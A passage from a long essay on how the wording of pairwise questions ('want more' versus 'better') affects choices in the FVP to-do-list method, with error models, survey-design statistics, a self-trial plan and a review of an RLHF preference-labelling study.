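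Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, favours a simpler version in which rejecting is harder than choosing and so produces more mistakes. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer an option and that everyone chooses without error, but a quarter of people, whichever option they prefer, reject the wrong one. Then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60 per cent end up with the option when rejecting, and 40 per cent reject it. The shares choosing and rejecting the option add up to 110 per cent, even though nobody has weighed strengths and weaknesses differently in the two tasks.

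Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that people no longer see the old descriptions the same way. When they had people rate the attributes again, the "average" parent, once neutral, seemed quite good. They wrote two new custody problems with updated attributes, and the totals for the parent with both strong advantages and strong disadvantages were 128 and 119 per cent.

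Mistakes do not easily explain the 128 per cent, which is the sum of the 71 per cent who awarded custody to that parent and the 57 per cent who denied it. Random mistakes can pull a 71 per cent preference down towards 50 per cent but not below it, and only 43 per cent of those rejecting left the parent with custody. If the 552 participants were split about equally between the two questions, that is more than two standard errors below half. Ganzach, who knows of no study with this design that supports compatibility over accentuation, does not discuss this result. Shafir's explanation therefore seems to hold for some carefully matched pairs. For an ordinary list, the more useful finding is that people tell options apart less well when they reject.

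The usual results of asking people to select or reject may not apply to a list of chores. *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject* reports two experiments in which those results reversed when all the options were bad. People accentuated differences more when the instruction suited the options, that is, when they selected among good ones or rejected among bad ones. If every task on a list is unpleasant, "Which of these would I rather put off?" might get more consistent answers than "Which do I want more?"

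### What the benchmark gets for free

FVP also gives the benchmark an advantage unrelated to grammar, because the challenger needs a yes to replace it. A no, a tie, a shrug or a moment's inattention leaves the benchmark in place. One parent who commented on Bradshaw's post relies on this with a four-year-old, offering one alternative at a time against a default that stands if the child refuses to answer.

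For pleasant tasks, the two influences oppose each other, because the challenger gains from being the subject of the question but the benchmark wins any tie. For unpleasant tasks, both favor the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is cleaning the oven and the challenger is a tax return that matters slightly more. The user thinks more about what is unpleasant about the tax return, doesn't feel a clear yes, and moves on. If the tax return had been higher on the list, both influences would have favored it.

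This qualifies Bradshaw's observation that comparing in pairs makes an unpleasant task harder to skip. The effect should be stronger for a task that is already the benchmark than for one further down the list. Nobody has measured either influence in people using FVP, so how much they matter on a real list is unknown.

### How single mistakes add up

A small chance of error in each answer can become a large chance of error over a whole list. Suppose one of *n* tasks is the best to do, and each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other answers and regardless of which two tasks are compared.

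If the best task is first on the list, it starts as the benchmark and wins only if the user answers all *n* − 1 comparisons correctly, so its chance of winning is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). If it is in a later place *k*, it has to beat the current benchmark and then each of the *n* − *k* tasks below it. That takes *n* − *k* + 1 correct answers, so its chance is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k* + 1). Mistakes made before the scan reaches it don't affect this chance, because it beats any benchmark if the user answers correctly.

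With 20 tasks and a 10 per cent error rate, the best task wins 14 per cent of the time from first place and 90 per cent of the time from last place. If it is equally likely to be in any place, it wins 40 per cent of the time on average. Being last also helps bad tasks. Even the worst task wins 10 per cent of the time from there, because a single error is enough.

Longer lists require much more accurate answers. With 80 tasks, as on Forster's list, the best task has only a 45 per cent chance of being chosen when it starts at the top, even if the error rate is 1 per cent.

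A bias towards the benchmark changes these figures a great deal. Let *m* be the chance that the user keeps the benchmark when the challenger is better, and *f* the chance that the user picks a worse challenger. The best of the *n* tasks wins with probability (1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1) if it is first in the list, and (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)^(*n* − *k*) if it is in a later place *k*. In each column of the table below, the two error rates average 10 per cent.

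| Place of the best task out of 20 | No bias (*m* = *f* = 10%) | Bias to benchmark (*m* = 18%, *f* = 2%) | Bias to challenger (*m* = 2%, *f* = 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14% | 68% | 2% |
| 10th | 31% | 67% | 13% |
| 15th | 53% | 74% | 36% |
| 20th | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| Average of all places | 40% | 69% | 27% |

Some bias towards the benchmark helps because the best task has to win as a challenger at most once but may have to win as the benchmark many times. This may be a point in favour of FVP's default. Too much bias is harmful, because a user who never says yes always does the first task on the list, which is the best one only 5 per cent of the time.

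If the earlier reasoning about direction is right, a list of treats would look more like the last column and a list of chores more like the middle one. FVP puts new and unfinished tasks at the end of the list, so when answers are unbiased or favour challengers, recent entries are much more likely to win than old ones.

The assumptions are severe, and most of them make the method look worse than it is. People probably make most of their mistakes between tasks that are nearly equal, and doing the second-best task first rarely does serious harm. Mistakes are also likely to be correlated. A student who underrates the term paper today because he dreads it will underrate it in every comparison. If he underrates it on only one day in ten, he will still choose it on the other nine, even when it is at the top of the list.

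A mistake in FVP also usually just delays the best task, since it stays on the list. If a worse challenger overtakes the best task, the best task keeps its mark and becomes the benchmark again once the user has done the challenger. If the best task loses as a challenger, the user considers it again after doing the task that beat it. The delay is harmless if the user tidies for twenty minutes before writing an essay, but not if they play video games for three hours on the day the essay is due.

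### What the guarantee needs

Bradshaw writes that FVP is "guaranteed to identify the top-priority task" when its assumptions hold. He is right if the user's answers are transitive, stable and error-free. At every point in the scan, the benchmark ranks above all the tasks the user has already passed. This remains true if the next challenger loses. If the challenger wins, it becomes the benchmark, and it ranks above the old benchmark and so, by transitivity, above everything the old benchmark ranked above. At the bottom of the list, the benchmark therefore ranks above every other task.

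Without transitivity, there may be no top task. Bradshaw put the paper above milk because of its deadline, and the workout above the paper because he wouldn't exercise later. Suppose he had also compared milk with the workout, and milk had won because the shop was about to close. Each answer is sensible, but together they form a circle, because a different reason decides each pair. When three tasks form a circle like this, the one listed last always wins in FVP, because it beats whichever of the other two won the earlier comparison. A vague "want" makes such circles more likely, since it lets users change the reason from pair to pair. A question with a single criterion, such as which deadline comes first, would prevent them.

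Direction effects cause a similar problem even with only two tasks. If someone would answer yes to both "Do I want the walk more than the game?" and "Do I want the game more than the walk?", FVP picks whichever task comes second on the list.

Changing preferences are less of a problem for the first task than for the later ones. Scanning 20 tasks takes a few minutes, and most people's preferences will last that long, but the remaining marks may have to stay accurate all afternoon. One of Bradshaw's readers asked how often the assumption that preferences are stable fails in practice, and said their own feelings about their listed tasks changed considerably over a day.

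Error-free answers are the least realistic requirement. The obvious safeguard is to compare every pair and do the task with the most wins. For 20 tasks this means 190 comparisons instead of 19, and few people would answer that many questions to choose a task. At a 10 per cent error rate, the best task would win 17.1 of its 19 comparisons on average and the second-best 16.3, so even the full comparison would often put another task ahead of the best one. But the winner would almost always be a good task, and the order of the list would no longer matter.

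A knockout tournament finds the best task more reliably than FVP with the same number of comparisons. Both take 19 to find a winner among 20 tasks, but in a knockout no task has to win more than five. At the same unbiased 10 per cent error rate, the best task wins about 63 per cent of the time in a knockout, compared with an average of 40 per cent under FVP. A knockout takes more bookkeeping, however, because it needs a bracket, while FVP needs only a mark beside some of the tasks. When one task is clearly ahead of the others, the user hardly ever gets a comparison wrong, so FVP loses little accuracy by being simpler.

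### Leaving the hard comparison until last

A reader of Bradshaw's post noticed the problem of repeated comparisons without doing any calculations. The reader sometimes strongly wanted to do a task in one respect and strongly wanted not to do it in another. Once such a task became the benchmark, every comparison with it was difficult, and each was another chance to mark another task by mistake.

The reader suggested giving such a task a special mark, leaving it out, and running FVP on the rest of the list. The user then compares the winner with the task set aside, so there is only one hard comparison, however long the list is. Bradshaw replied that he could imagine this being useful, since unclear preferences do sometimes make people skip the task they would endorse.

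In the simple model, setting a task aside is the same as moving it to the bottom of the list. If the task is the best of 20 and was in first place, its chance of winning rises from 14 to 90 per cent. But the user doesn't know whether it is the best, and if it isn't, it still has a 10 per cent chance of winning the final comparison by mistake, far more than from the top. The remedy therefore suits a task that the user suspects is important but keeps finding reasons to pass over. If the user set aside every awkward task, they would only have a second list of awkward tasks to compare with one another.

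With only one hard comparison left, the user also has time to answer it carefully. Asking it in both directions adds one question. If the task set aside wins both times, the direction of the question didn't decide the result. If the answers conflict, the two tasks are probably close, and writing down the reasons for each, as Hodges's participants did, is more likely to help than asking a third time.

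## How to test whether the wording changes the choices

A user can check whether direction decided their answer on a difficult pair by asking about it in both directions. To find out whether people generally choose different tasks when asked which is "better" than when asked which they "want more", a researcher has to change the question while everything else stays the same or varies only by chance. Researchers usually do this by putting each question to a different group of people or by putting both questions to everyone.

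### One question per person

A split-sample experiment divides a sample at random and gives each part a different version of the questionnaire (Martin, 2006, *Survey Questionnaire Construction*). The classic example is a test that Donald Rugg published in 1941 (described in Frankovic, *Forbid Or Allow?*). Half the sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid". In the first half, 54 per cent would forbid the speeches, while in the second, 75 per cent would not allow them.

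People were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two halves should have held much the same views on free speech. The 21-point gap therefore comes either from the change of verb or from chance differences between the halves. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other.

The drawback is that random groups always differ a little. With 100 people in each half, a 21-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Testing the choice between the term paper and the video games this way would require about 390 people per question for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,570 per question for a 5-point difference.

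A split sample also can't show how many people the wording affects. If everyone in Rugg's survey had answered both questions and the totals had been the same, anywhere from 21 to 71 per cent of them could have given conflicting answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) criticise research on moral judgements because separate groups alone can't show how extensive framing effects are.

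Group totals can hide a wording effect completely. If a new question moved some people towards duty and as many others towards pleasure, the total would not change. People can have stable but opposite preferences. In an experiment in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), people answered the same two yes-or-no questions about snacks ten times each, and most never changed an answer. Nine consistently ranked fruit snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, while six consistently had the opposite order.

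A gap between the answers to two wordings doesn't show what caused it. One popular explanation of Rugg's result is that people with moderate views find "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme and say no to both. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reports ten experiments in which this was only part of the explanation, because the answers to "allow" questions also have less clearly defined meanings. If "want more" and "better" led to different choices, similar follow-up work would be needed to find out which of the reasons for a changed answer was responsible.

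### Both questions to the same person

In a within-person design, everyone answers both questions, so differences between people matter much less. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) compared the two designs in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six experiments with 13,163 American adults, randomly assigning people to answer once or twice. Three of the experiments changed a phrase in the question, for example from "welfare" to "assistance to the poor". Across all six, asking twice shrank the effects by 20 per cent on average but roughly halved their standard errors.

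A within-person test, in which each person sees both wordings, is usually more accurate than a split-sample test, even though it underestimates the effect. Suppose the true effect is 10 points and a split-sample test measures it with a standard error of 3 points. The within-person estimate will be 2 points too low on average, but its standard error is only 1.5 points, so its typical error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. The split-sample test is more accurate only when the effect is more than about four times the split-sample standard error, which requires a very large effect or a very large sample.

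For choices between two options, though, the shrinkage can be much more than 20 per cent. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 students two versions of the same problem, about 25 or 50 minutes apart. In one problem, the students chose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease, and the versions described the results as either lives saved or deaths. In the other, they voted for one of two candidates, and the versions differed in which candidate stood for the status quo. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 89 students the disease problem and a pair of lotteries described in two ways. Both teams randomised the order, so the first answers alone make up a split-sample test.

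| Problem | Source | Effect in first answers | Effect in both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | LeBoeuf and Shafir | 32 points | 14 points |
| Candidates | LeBoeuf and Shafir | 16 points | 5 points |
| Disease | Lambdin and Shaffer | 49 points | 28 points |
| Lotteries | Lambdin and Shaffer | 57 points | 63 points |

The 14 points, for instance, are the difference between the 21 per cent of students who switched in the predicted direction and the 7 per cent who switched the other way. Lambdin and Shaffer correctly stress that both analyses of their data led to the same conclusions, but the disease effect fell by more than 40 per cent.

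Asking the same person both questions can hide an effect of wording, most likely because people want to look consistent. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that students who enjoy thinking hard gave matching answers to the two versions of the disease problem more often than other students did (79 against 65 per cent), yet the description influenced their first answers just as much. So someone who picks the term paper under both "want more" and "better" may be sticking to their first answer.

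People who see both questions can also exaggerate the difference between them. Martin explains that people tend to assume a second question is about something new, and reinterpret it to fit. If they are asked which task they want more and then which is better, they may infer that the researcher expects a contrast. In the survey on happiness and choice described earlier, the difference was bigger among people who saw both questions.

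Researchers commonly put filler questions or a delay between the versions to stop people connecting them, as Aczel, Szollosi and Bago note in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. It isn't clear that this helps much. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between the two questions within a survey and found that it made hardly any difference. People are also worse at spotting an experiment's purpose than researchers fear. When Lambdin and Shaffer showed 72 students both versions of three problems, between 3 and 32 per cent worked out the purpose of each experiment, even with very lenient marking. More people would probably guess the purpose if the versions were short sentences that differed by a word or two.

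*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how carryover, the influence of one answer on the next, affects the result. Let τ be the true effect of the wording and δ the difference in average carryover between the two orders of asking.

- The first answers alone give τ.
- The second answers alone give τ + δ.
- The average of the two gives τ + δ/2.

Carryover that is equal in both orders cancels out. For example, δ is zero if everyone becomes slightly more dutiful on the second question, whichever question that is. But if people copy their first answer, the measured effect shrinks. Suppose 40 per cent would choose the paper under "want more" and 60 per cent under "better", but half of all people repeat their first answer. Then 50 per cent choose the paper on the second question in both orders, and the average effect is 10 points instead of 20.

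Liu and Zhang advise against testing for carryover and using all the answers if the test finds none, because a carryover test usually has less power than the test for the wording effect itself. They prefer to justify the assumption and report how large the gap, δ, would have to be to overturn the result. In their example, a "welfare" experiment with 453 people, the effect on a three-point scale was 0.289 in the first answers (standard error 0.070) and 0.278 in all answers (0.033). By their formula, the result would stay significant unless δ exceeded 0.43, which is larger than the effect itself.

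For tasks, then, a sensible design puts both questions to everyone in random order and analyses the first answers separately as well.

### The same question twice

All of these designs need a measure of how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) gave people a choice, such as one between two political candidates, and repeated it moments later. People picked the same option only about 75 per cent of the time.

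In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, randomly switching the sides on which the patients appeared. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time on hard pairs, which divided opinion, and at most 1 per cent of the time on easy pairs. At that rate, a participant asked about the same hard pair twice would give different answers roughly one time in five, since either answer could be the unusual one. Few of these changes were accidental, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in under 2 per cent of cases.

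The ordinary rate of switching can therefore range from about 1 to 25 per cent, depending on the pairs. A tester has to measure it with the same kind of pairs and the same delay as in the main test.

Inconsistent answers also make wording effects look smaller. Clayton and colleagues assume that people have a true preference but report the opposite with some probability *e*. A person's two answers to the same question then agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so 75 per cent agreement implies an *e* of about 15 per cent. If a share ρ of people truly prefer the dutiful task, the share who pick it is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)ρ. Errors therefore multiply any difference between the wordings by 1 − 2*e*. At this error rate, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 14.

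If one question is harder to answer than the other, errors can also make people's choices differ when their preferences don't. Imagine that 80 per cent of people prefer the paper by either criterion, but that they make errors 5 per cent of the time under "want more" and 20 per cent under "better". The paper then gets 77 per cent of the picks under the first question and 68 per cent under the second. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), which compares people's choices between lotteries with the values they put on them, calls such mismatches "apparent inconsistencies". Repeating both questions shows whether one produces more errors.

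### Order, paraphrases and pairs

Each task should be the challenger half the time under each question. If the games were always the challenger under "want more" and always the benchmark under "better", an effect of which task was the challenger could be mistaken for an effect of the criterion.

One sentence per criterion isn't enough, because every sentence has its own quirks. Even swapping "forbid" for "not allow" doesn't always change the answers. Frankovic reports that in a 1989 American survey 34 per cent would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35 per cent would not allow it. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, ran 12 split-sample experiments, mostly on opposites that people used to rate a text, such as "personal" and "impersonal". Only five of the 13 word pairs had an effect that was consistent across the experiments.

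A tester could use three questions about wanting ("Which do I want to do more?", "Which would I rather do?", "Which do I feel more like doing?") and three about merit. If the wanting questions produce similar picks, and these differ from the picks under the merit questions, the change of criterion probably explains the difference. If questions with the same meaning produce different picks more often than repeating the same question does, the difference is a framing effect.

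The tester should also fix the pairs before anyone answers, because in a live FVP scan one changed answer changes the benchmark, and two scans of the same list soon compare different pairs. Deciding in advance which task in each pair is pleasant and which is dutiful also removes the temptation to relabel them after seeing the answers.

### Counting the switches

Here is an invented result for 100 pairs, each with a pleasant and a dutiful task, with the two questions in random order.

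| | Dutiful task under "better" | Pleasant task under "better" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutiful task under "want more" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Pleasant task under "want more" | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The McNemar test uses only the 18 pairs in which the answer changed and leaves out the other 82. If the wording had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3 per cent of the time (exact two-sided *p* = 0.03). The dutiful task gains 10 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 18). If the same totals of 40 and 50 had come from two separate sets of 100 answers, *p* would have been about 0.16.

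The 18 per cent switch rate means little without the rate when the wording is repeated. Suppose that 12 of 100 similar pairs switch when people answer the same question twice, six in each direction. The six extra switches under the changed wording could easily be chance. The imbalance in the direction of the switches is better evidence, because ordinary wavering should produce about as many switches one way as the other. But the total rate can reveal an effect of wording that the McNemar test misses. If "better" moved 15 pairs towards duty and 15 away from it, the test would detect no effect, yet 30 switches against 12 would be hard to explain by chance.

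The *p*-value also assumes that the 100 pairs are independent, but pairs that share a task or a person are not. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and each task is in nine of them. If the term paper appeared in 20 of the 100 pairs and accounted for ten of the 14 switches towards duty, removing it would leave four switches each way, so the overall shift towards duty would be due to that one task.

Similarly, if ten people answered ten pairs each, and the shifts in one person's answers had a correlation of only 0.1, the 100 pairs would contain about as much information as 53 independent ones, and *p* would rise to about 0.1. The tester can use each task and each person only once, which requires many people, or use a statistical model that accounts for repeated tasks and people.

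### One score per task and question

The Bradley-Terry model does this for tasks. It gives each task a score and predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. To test wording, the scores have to be able to change with the question:

log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* = (β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*) + *w*(γ*ᵢ* − γ*ⱼ*)

Here *w* is 0 for "want more" and 1 for "better", β is a task's score under "want more", and γ is what "better" adds to that score. If the paper's β is 0.4 lower than the games' and its γ is 1.2 higher, its chance of winning rises from 40 per cent under "want more" to 69 per cent under "better". A term for the wording alone would cancel out, because it would raise both scores equally. Another term can allow for any advantage of being the challenger, and further terms can allow for differences between people.

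With ten tasks there are nine γs to estimate, because only the differences between tasks affect the choices. A tester who has already labelled each task as dutiful or not can instead estimate a single number, how much the word "better" shifts choices toward dutiful tasks, and will need far less data to detect that shift.

Errors complicate this model too. If the answers to one question are noisier, all the scores for that question will be closer together, and this will appear as a change in the γs. A change in the order of the tasks is therefore better evidence than a change in the distances between their scores.

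The model also cannot represent circular preferences. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer to see labels, checks for them with a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 if a person's choices contain no circular groups of three and falls towards 0 as the number of such groups grows. Eight tasks form 56 groups of three, of which at most 20 can be circular, and random answers would produce 14 circular groups on average. Calculating the coefficient separately for each question would test the earlier suggestion that a vague "want" leads to more circular preferences than a question with a single criterion.

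### When nothing seems to change

If nine pairs had switched towards duty and eight had switched the other way, the McNemar test would give a *p*-value of 1. A high *p*-value doesn't prove that the wording is irrelevant, because a test with only ten pairs, for example, would rarely detect an effect even if there were one.

An equivalence test presumes that the wording has an effect large enough to matter unless the data rule one out. The tester first sets limits, in either direction, within which an effect would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside them. For nine switches against eight, the interval runs from about −6 to +8 points, which is good evidence against an effect of 10 points or more but not against one of 5 points. Ruling out an effect of 5 points at the same rate of switching would take nearly 600 independent pairs.

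The communist speech question is a real example of a one-point gap between wordings. How strongly such a gap suggests no effect depends on the sample size. With 700 people per version, it would rule out a true gap of more than about 5 points, but with 100 per version, even a true gap of 10 points would remain possible.

The limits should depend on how the list will be used, and the tester has to set them before seeing the data. Somebody who mostly chooses between chores might not care if the wording changes one pick in 20, but they might care if that pick could be a term paper due that day.

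### How many pairs to expect

A rough estimate of the effect helps in planning a test. In a simple model, each task has one score for how much the chooser wants it and another for how good it is. If the differences between the two tasks in a pair on these scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with mean zero and correlation *r*, asking which task the chooser wants more and asking which is better will give different answers with probability arccos(*r*)/π.

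The formula comes from geometry. Each question divides the possible pairs into two halves along a line, and the angle between the lines is arccos(*r*). The questions lead to different choices for pairs in the two wedges between the lines, which together make up arccos(*r*)/π of the full circle.

| Correlation between the criteria | Pairs that split |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 25% |
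| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

Two criteria that are almost the same can favour different tasks in one pair in seven, mostly pairs in which the tasks are close. The average disagreement of 17 per cent in the survey on happiness and choice corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86. Disagreement should be more common than in the table for pairs picked because pleasure and duty conflict, since one task tends to be more pleasant and the other more of a duty.

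The formula also shows why subtracting the ordinary rate of switching from the total gives the wrong answer. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and momentary noise makes up a fifth of the variation in each score difference. When the same question is asked twice, the score differences have a correlation of 0.8, so 20 per cent of pairs switch. With two different questions, the correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 24 per cent switch. Without noise, the two criteria would give different choices for 14 per cent of pairs, but subtraction leaves only 4 per cent. This figure is too low because noise and wording mostly affect the same close pairs and often cancel each other out.

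### A trial with one person and one list

Someone with a single task list can't divide themselves into random groups, but they can divide their days.

1. Choose two questions, the main outcome and the number of days before starting.
2. Label each task as pleasant, dutiful or neither when adding it to the list.
3. Group the days into blocks of two. An app or a friend tosses a coin to decide which day of the block gets "want more" and which gets "better". In every third block, use the same question on both days to measure ordinary variation.
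4. Each morning, uncover the day's question, scrap the old marks and scan the list.
5. Write down the first task picked, its label, and how long the work on it lasted.
6. The next morning, before uncovering the new question, rate from 0 to 10 how much you regret starting with that task. Use the same sentence every time.

The time worked on the chosen task matters because it shows whether the user acts on the stated preference. A wording that always leads the user to choose the term paper doesn't help if they then spend the afternoon avoiding it.

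Forty days make 20 blocks of two days, one for each question. Suppose the user starts with a dutiful task on 14 of the "better" days and 8 of the "want more" days, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the two days differ in ten blocks, the dutiful task came first on the "better" day in eight of them and on the "want more" day in two. The exact McNemar test then gives a *p*-value of 0.11, which isn't convincing. The user would need about 82 days for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

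Unfinished tasks also stay on the list from one day to the next. Choosing by "want more" leaves the dutiful tasks for the "better" day that follows, while choosing by "better" uses some of them up, so the second days will tend to exaggerate the difference. Comparing only the first days of the blocks reduces this problem but discards half the data. Bradshaw also suspected that varying the phrasing could itself make the method work again. Rotating several paraphrases of each question keeps the novelty equal for both criteria.

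Regret isn't a neutral measure either. By the next morning the fun of the game is over and the deadline is closer, so regret ratings probably favour the question about merit. The user can partly correct for this by also rating regret about the tasks left undone, including the pleasant ones.

People testing their own list can't be blinded to the wording, because they have to read the question to answer it and they know that another version exists. Respondents in a split-sample survey also read the question, but they don't know about the other version. Someone who expects "better" to make them more disciplined may work harder on days with that wording because of the expectation alone. Drawing the question only in the morning at least stops them from saving up unpleasant tasks for a "better" day, and a friend who doesn't know the schedule can label the tasks.

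## Experiments that changed only the question

A trial on one person's to-do list can detect only a large effect of wording, and the result may not hold for other people. In other fields, researchers have given many people the same pairs, or very similar ones, and changed the question. The experiment closest to a comparison of "want more" with "better" comes from research on training AI systems.

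### Judging a van's route

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to earn as many points as it can. A reward function sets the points for each step. For many jobs nobody can write a reward function that captures what people want, so developers show people two examples of behaviour at a time, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. The fitting assumes that people judge by a particular standard, and if they use a different one, the system may learn the wrong rewards.

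While other researchers have tried to improve the assumption, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit it. In one experiment, they changed only the question. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid, having learned the scoring by driving the van themselves. They lost one point for an ordinary move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Hitting a sheep lost them 50 points and ended the trip.

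The team wanted to get people to use one of two scoring rules. *Partial return* adds up the points earned on the path shown and ignores what comes next. *Regret* measures how much worse the path has left the van than perfect driving would have, so it takes the rest of the trip into account. Suppose the destination is five moves away. Path A goes three squares straight towards it. Path B goes one square out of its way to collect a coin, then two squares towards the destination.

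| | Points so far | Moves left | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| Path B | −2 | 4 | 44 | 1 |

Path B has the higher partial return, but path A has the lower regret. B resembles a want option and A a should option, since B gives more now and A gives more in total.

Each participant answered one of three questions, assigned at random:

- "Which path do you prefer?", the neutral version
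- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", aimed at partial return
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?", aimed at regret

Nine people per question passed the checks on attention and understanding. Each judged 50 pairs, and the same pairs appeared under all three questions.

Partial return correctly predicted 54.8 per cent of the answers under "prefer" and 65.2 per cent under "immediate outcomes", a statistically significant rise. The "better decision-making" question, designed to favour regret, had no such effect. Regret predicted 69.9 per cent of the answers under "prefer" and 68.7 per cent under that question. A second measure, which also uses the size of the difference between the paths, moved slightly in the intended direction, but chance could easily explain that (*p* = 0.69).

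So people who were asked what they preferred already chose much as if they had been asked about good decisions. Bradshaw did the same when he answered a question about wanting with a judgement about what he ought to do. The "immediate outcomes" question could change the answers more because it excluded something people would normally consider, the van's prospects after the path. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plotted the answers, those prospects still seemed to have some influence on people under every question.

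The team also tried stronger methods. One experiment taught people how to apply a rule and told them to use it, and another showed people each path's partial return or regret. The table shows how well each rule predicted people's answers without and with the attempt to steer them towards it.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
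| Teaching the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Displaying the scores | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Teaching had about twice the effect of rewording on partial return, although the taught groups also got a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?". Afterwards, these groups rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People can apply a standard quite consistently without fully endorsing it, which is a reason to be careful about judging a comparison question by how well people follow it.

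The first figures in the table don't isolate the effect of asking "better" instead of "prefer". Everyone in the display experiment answered "Which shows better behavior?", but that experiment also used different pairs and recruited its participants from a different website, so the lower figures may have other causes.

### When luck enters

In a second version of the experiment, the team added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could turn out badly and vice versa. Suppose a van close to its destination enters a tunnel. This is a mistake because the van will probably come out further away, but it happens to come out closer. Regret still counts the mistake against the path, while a third rule, *change in expected return*, gives the path credit for where the van ended up.

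Ten people answered each question. To favour the third rule, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but this shifted the answers significantly towards regret instead. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to favour regret but produced no significant shift towards it. Regret predicted 61.2 per cent of the answers to that question, compared with 65.9 per cent under the neutral question, so any shift was away from regret.

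"To start with" may have led people to imagine choosing a route before they knew where the tunnel would take them. Whatever the reason, people who had thought carefully about the questions failed to predict their effects, even after proposing candidates, drawing up a shortlist for each rule and voting on it. Forster's expectation that "want" makes chores feel less like chores is the same kind of prediction, and has been tested less.

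Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the new questions helped a system learn. They fitted reward functions to batches of answers and counted how often a van guided by those functions drove almost perfectly. Without tunnels, both reworded questions led to near-perfect driving more often than "prefer" did. With tunnels, "prefer to start with" still did better than "prefer", but "better decision-making" did so only with larger batches.

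The improvement from "better decision-making" in the version without tunnels is puzzling, because the answers had hardly changed. The team judged these results by looking at the curves, without a significance test. All the batches for a question also came from the same nine or ten people, so a few especially careful participants could have caused the improvement.

### What nine people per question can show

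The significant result for "immediate outcomes" is less secure than its *p*-value suggests, because the test treats each pair as independent even though only nine people answered each question. By a rough calculation, the *p*-value for the ten-point rise would be well below 0.01 if answers from the same person were uncorrelated, but about 0.1 if their correlation were only 0.05.

Exclusions are another weakness. In the version without tunnels, the team removed 33 of the 60 participants, either for a low score on a comprehension survey or for preferring a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. They settled for nine people per question because they couldn't find a tenth who passed under "better decision-making" before the participant pool might have changed. People were removed after answering their assigned question, so the question could have affected who stayed in. Exclusion rates were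 fairly similar across the three questions, at 50 to 59 per cent, which makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

The result for "better decision-making" is not good evidence that wording makes no difference, either. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −7 to +5 points. With a correlation of 0.05, it would run from about −12 to +10, so the experiment could have missed a shift as large as the one under "immediate outcomes".

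Ordinary inconsistency may also have hidden part of the effect. The team didn't measure how often people changed their answers to the same question, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a measurement for another AI training task. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Under the error model in the previous section, that corresponds to a 20 per cent chance of error in each answer. If people were equally unreliable about the van, a true shift of 17 points would have appeared as about 10.

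The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that a question can direct attention to immediate results, and hardly any evidence about the difference between asking with "prefer" and asking with "better". A repeat with several hundred people who each judged a few pairs would be much more informative than one with nine people who each judged hundreds.

### Bad events and government priorities

Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, had a much larger sample of 1,763 people in Britain and 2,304 in the United States. Each person saw six random pairs drawn from a list of 41 problems, such as rising prices, illegal immigration and shark attacks, and answered one of three questions:

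- "Which of these do you think is worse?"
- "Which of these do you think is a worse problem in the [US/UK]?"
- a question about which of the two problems the country's government should make a "higher priority" to fix

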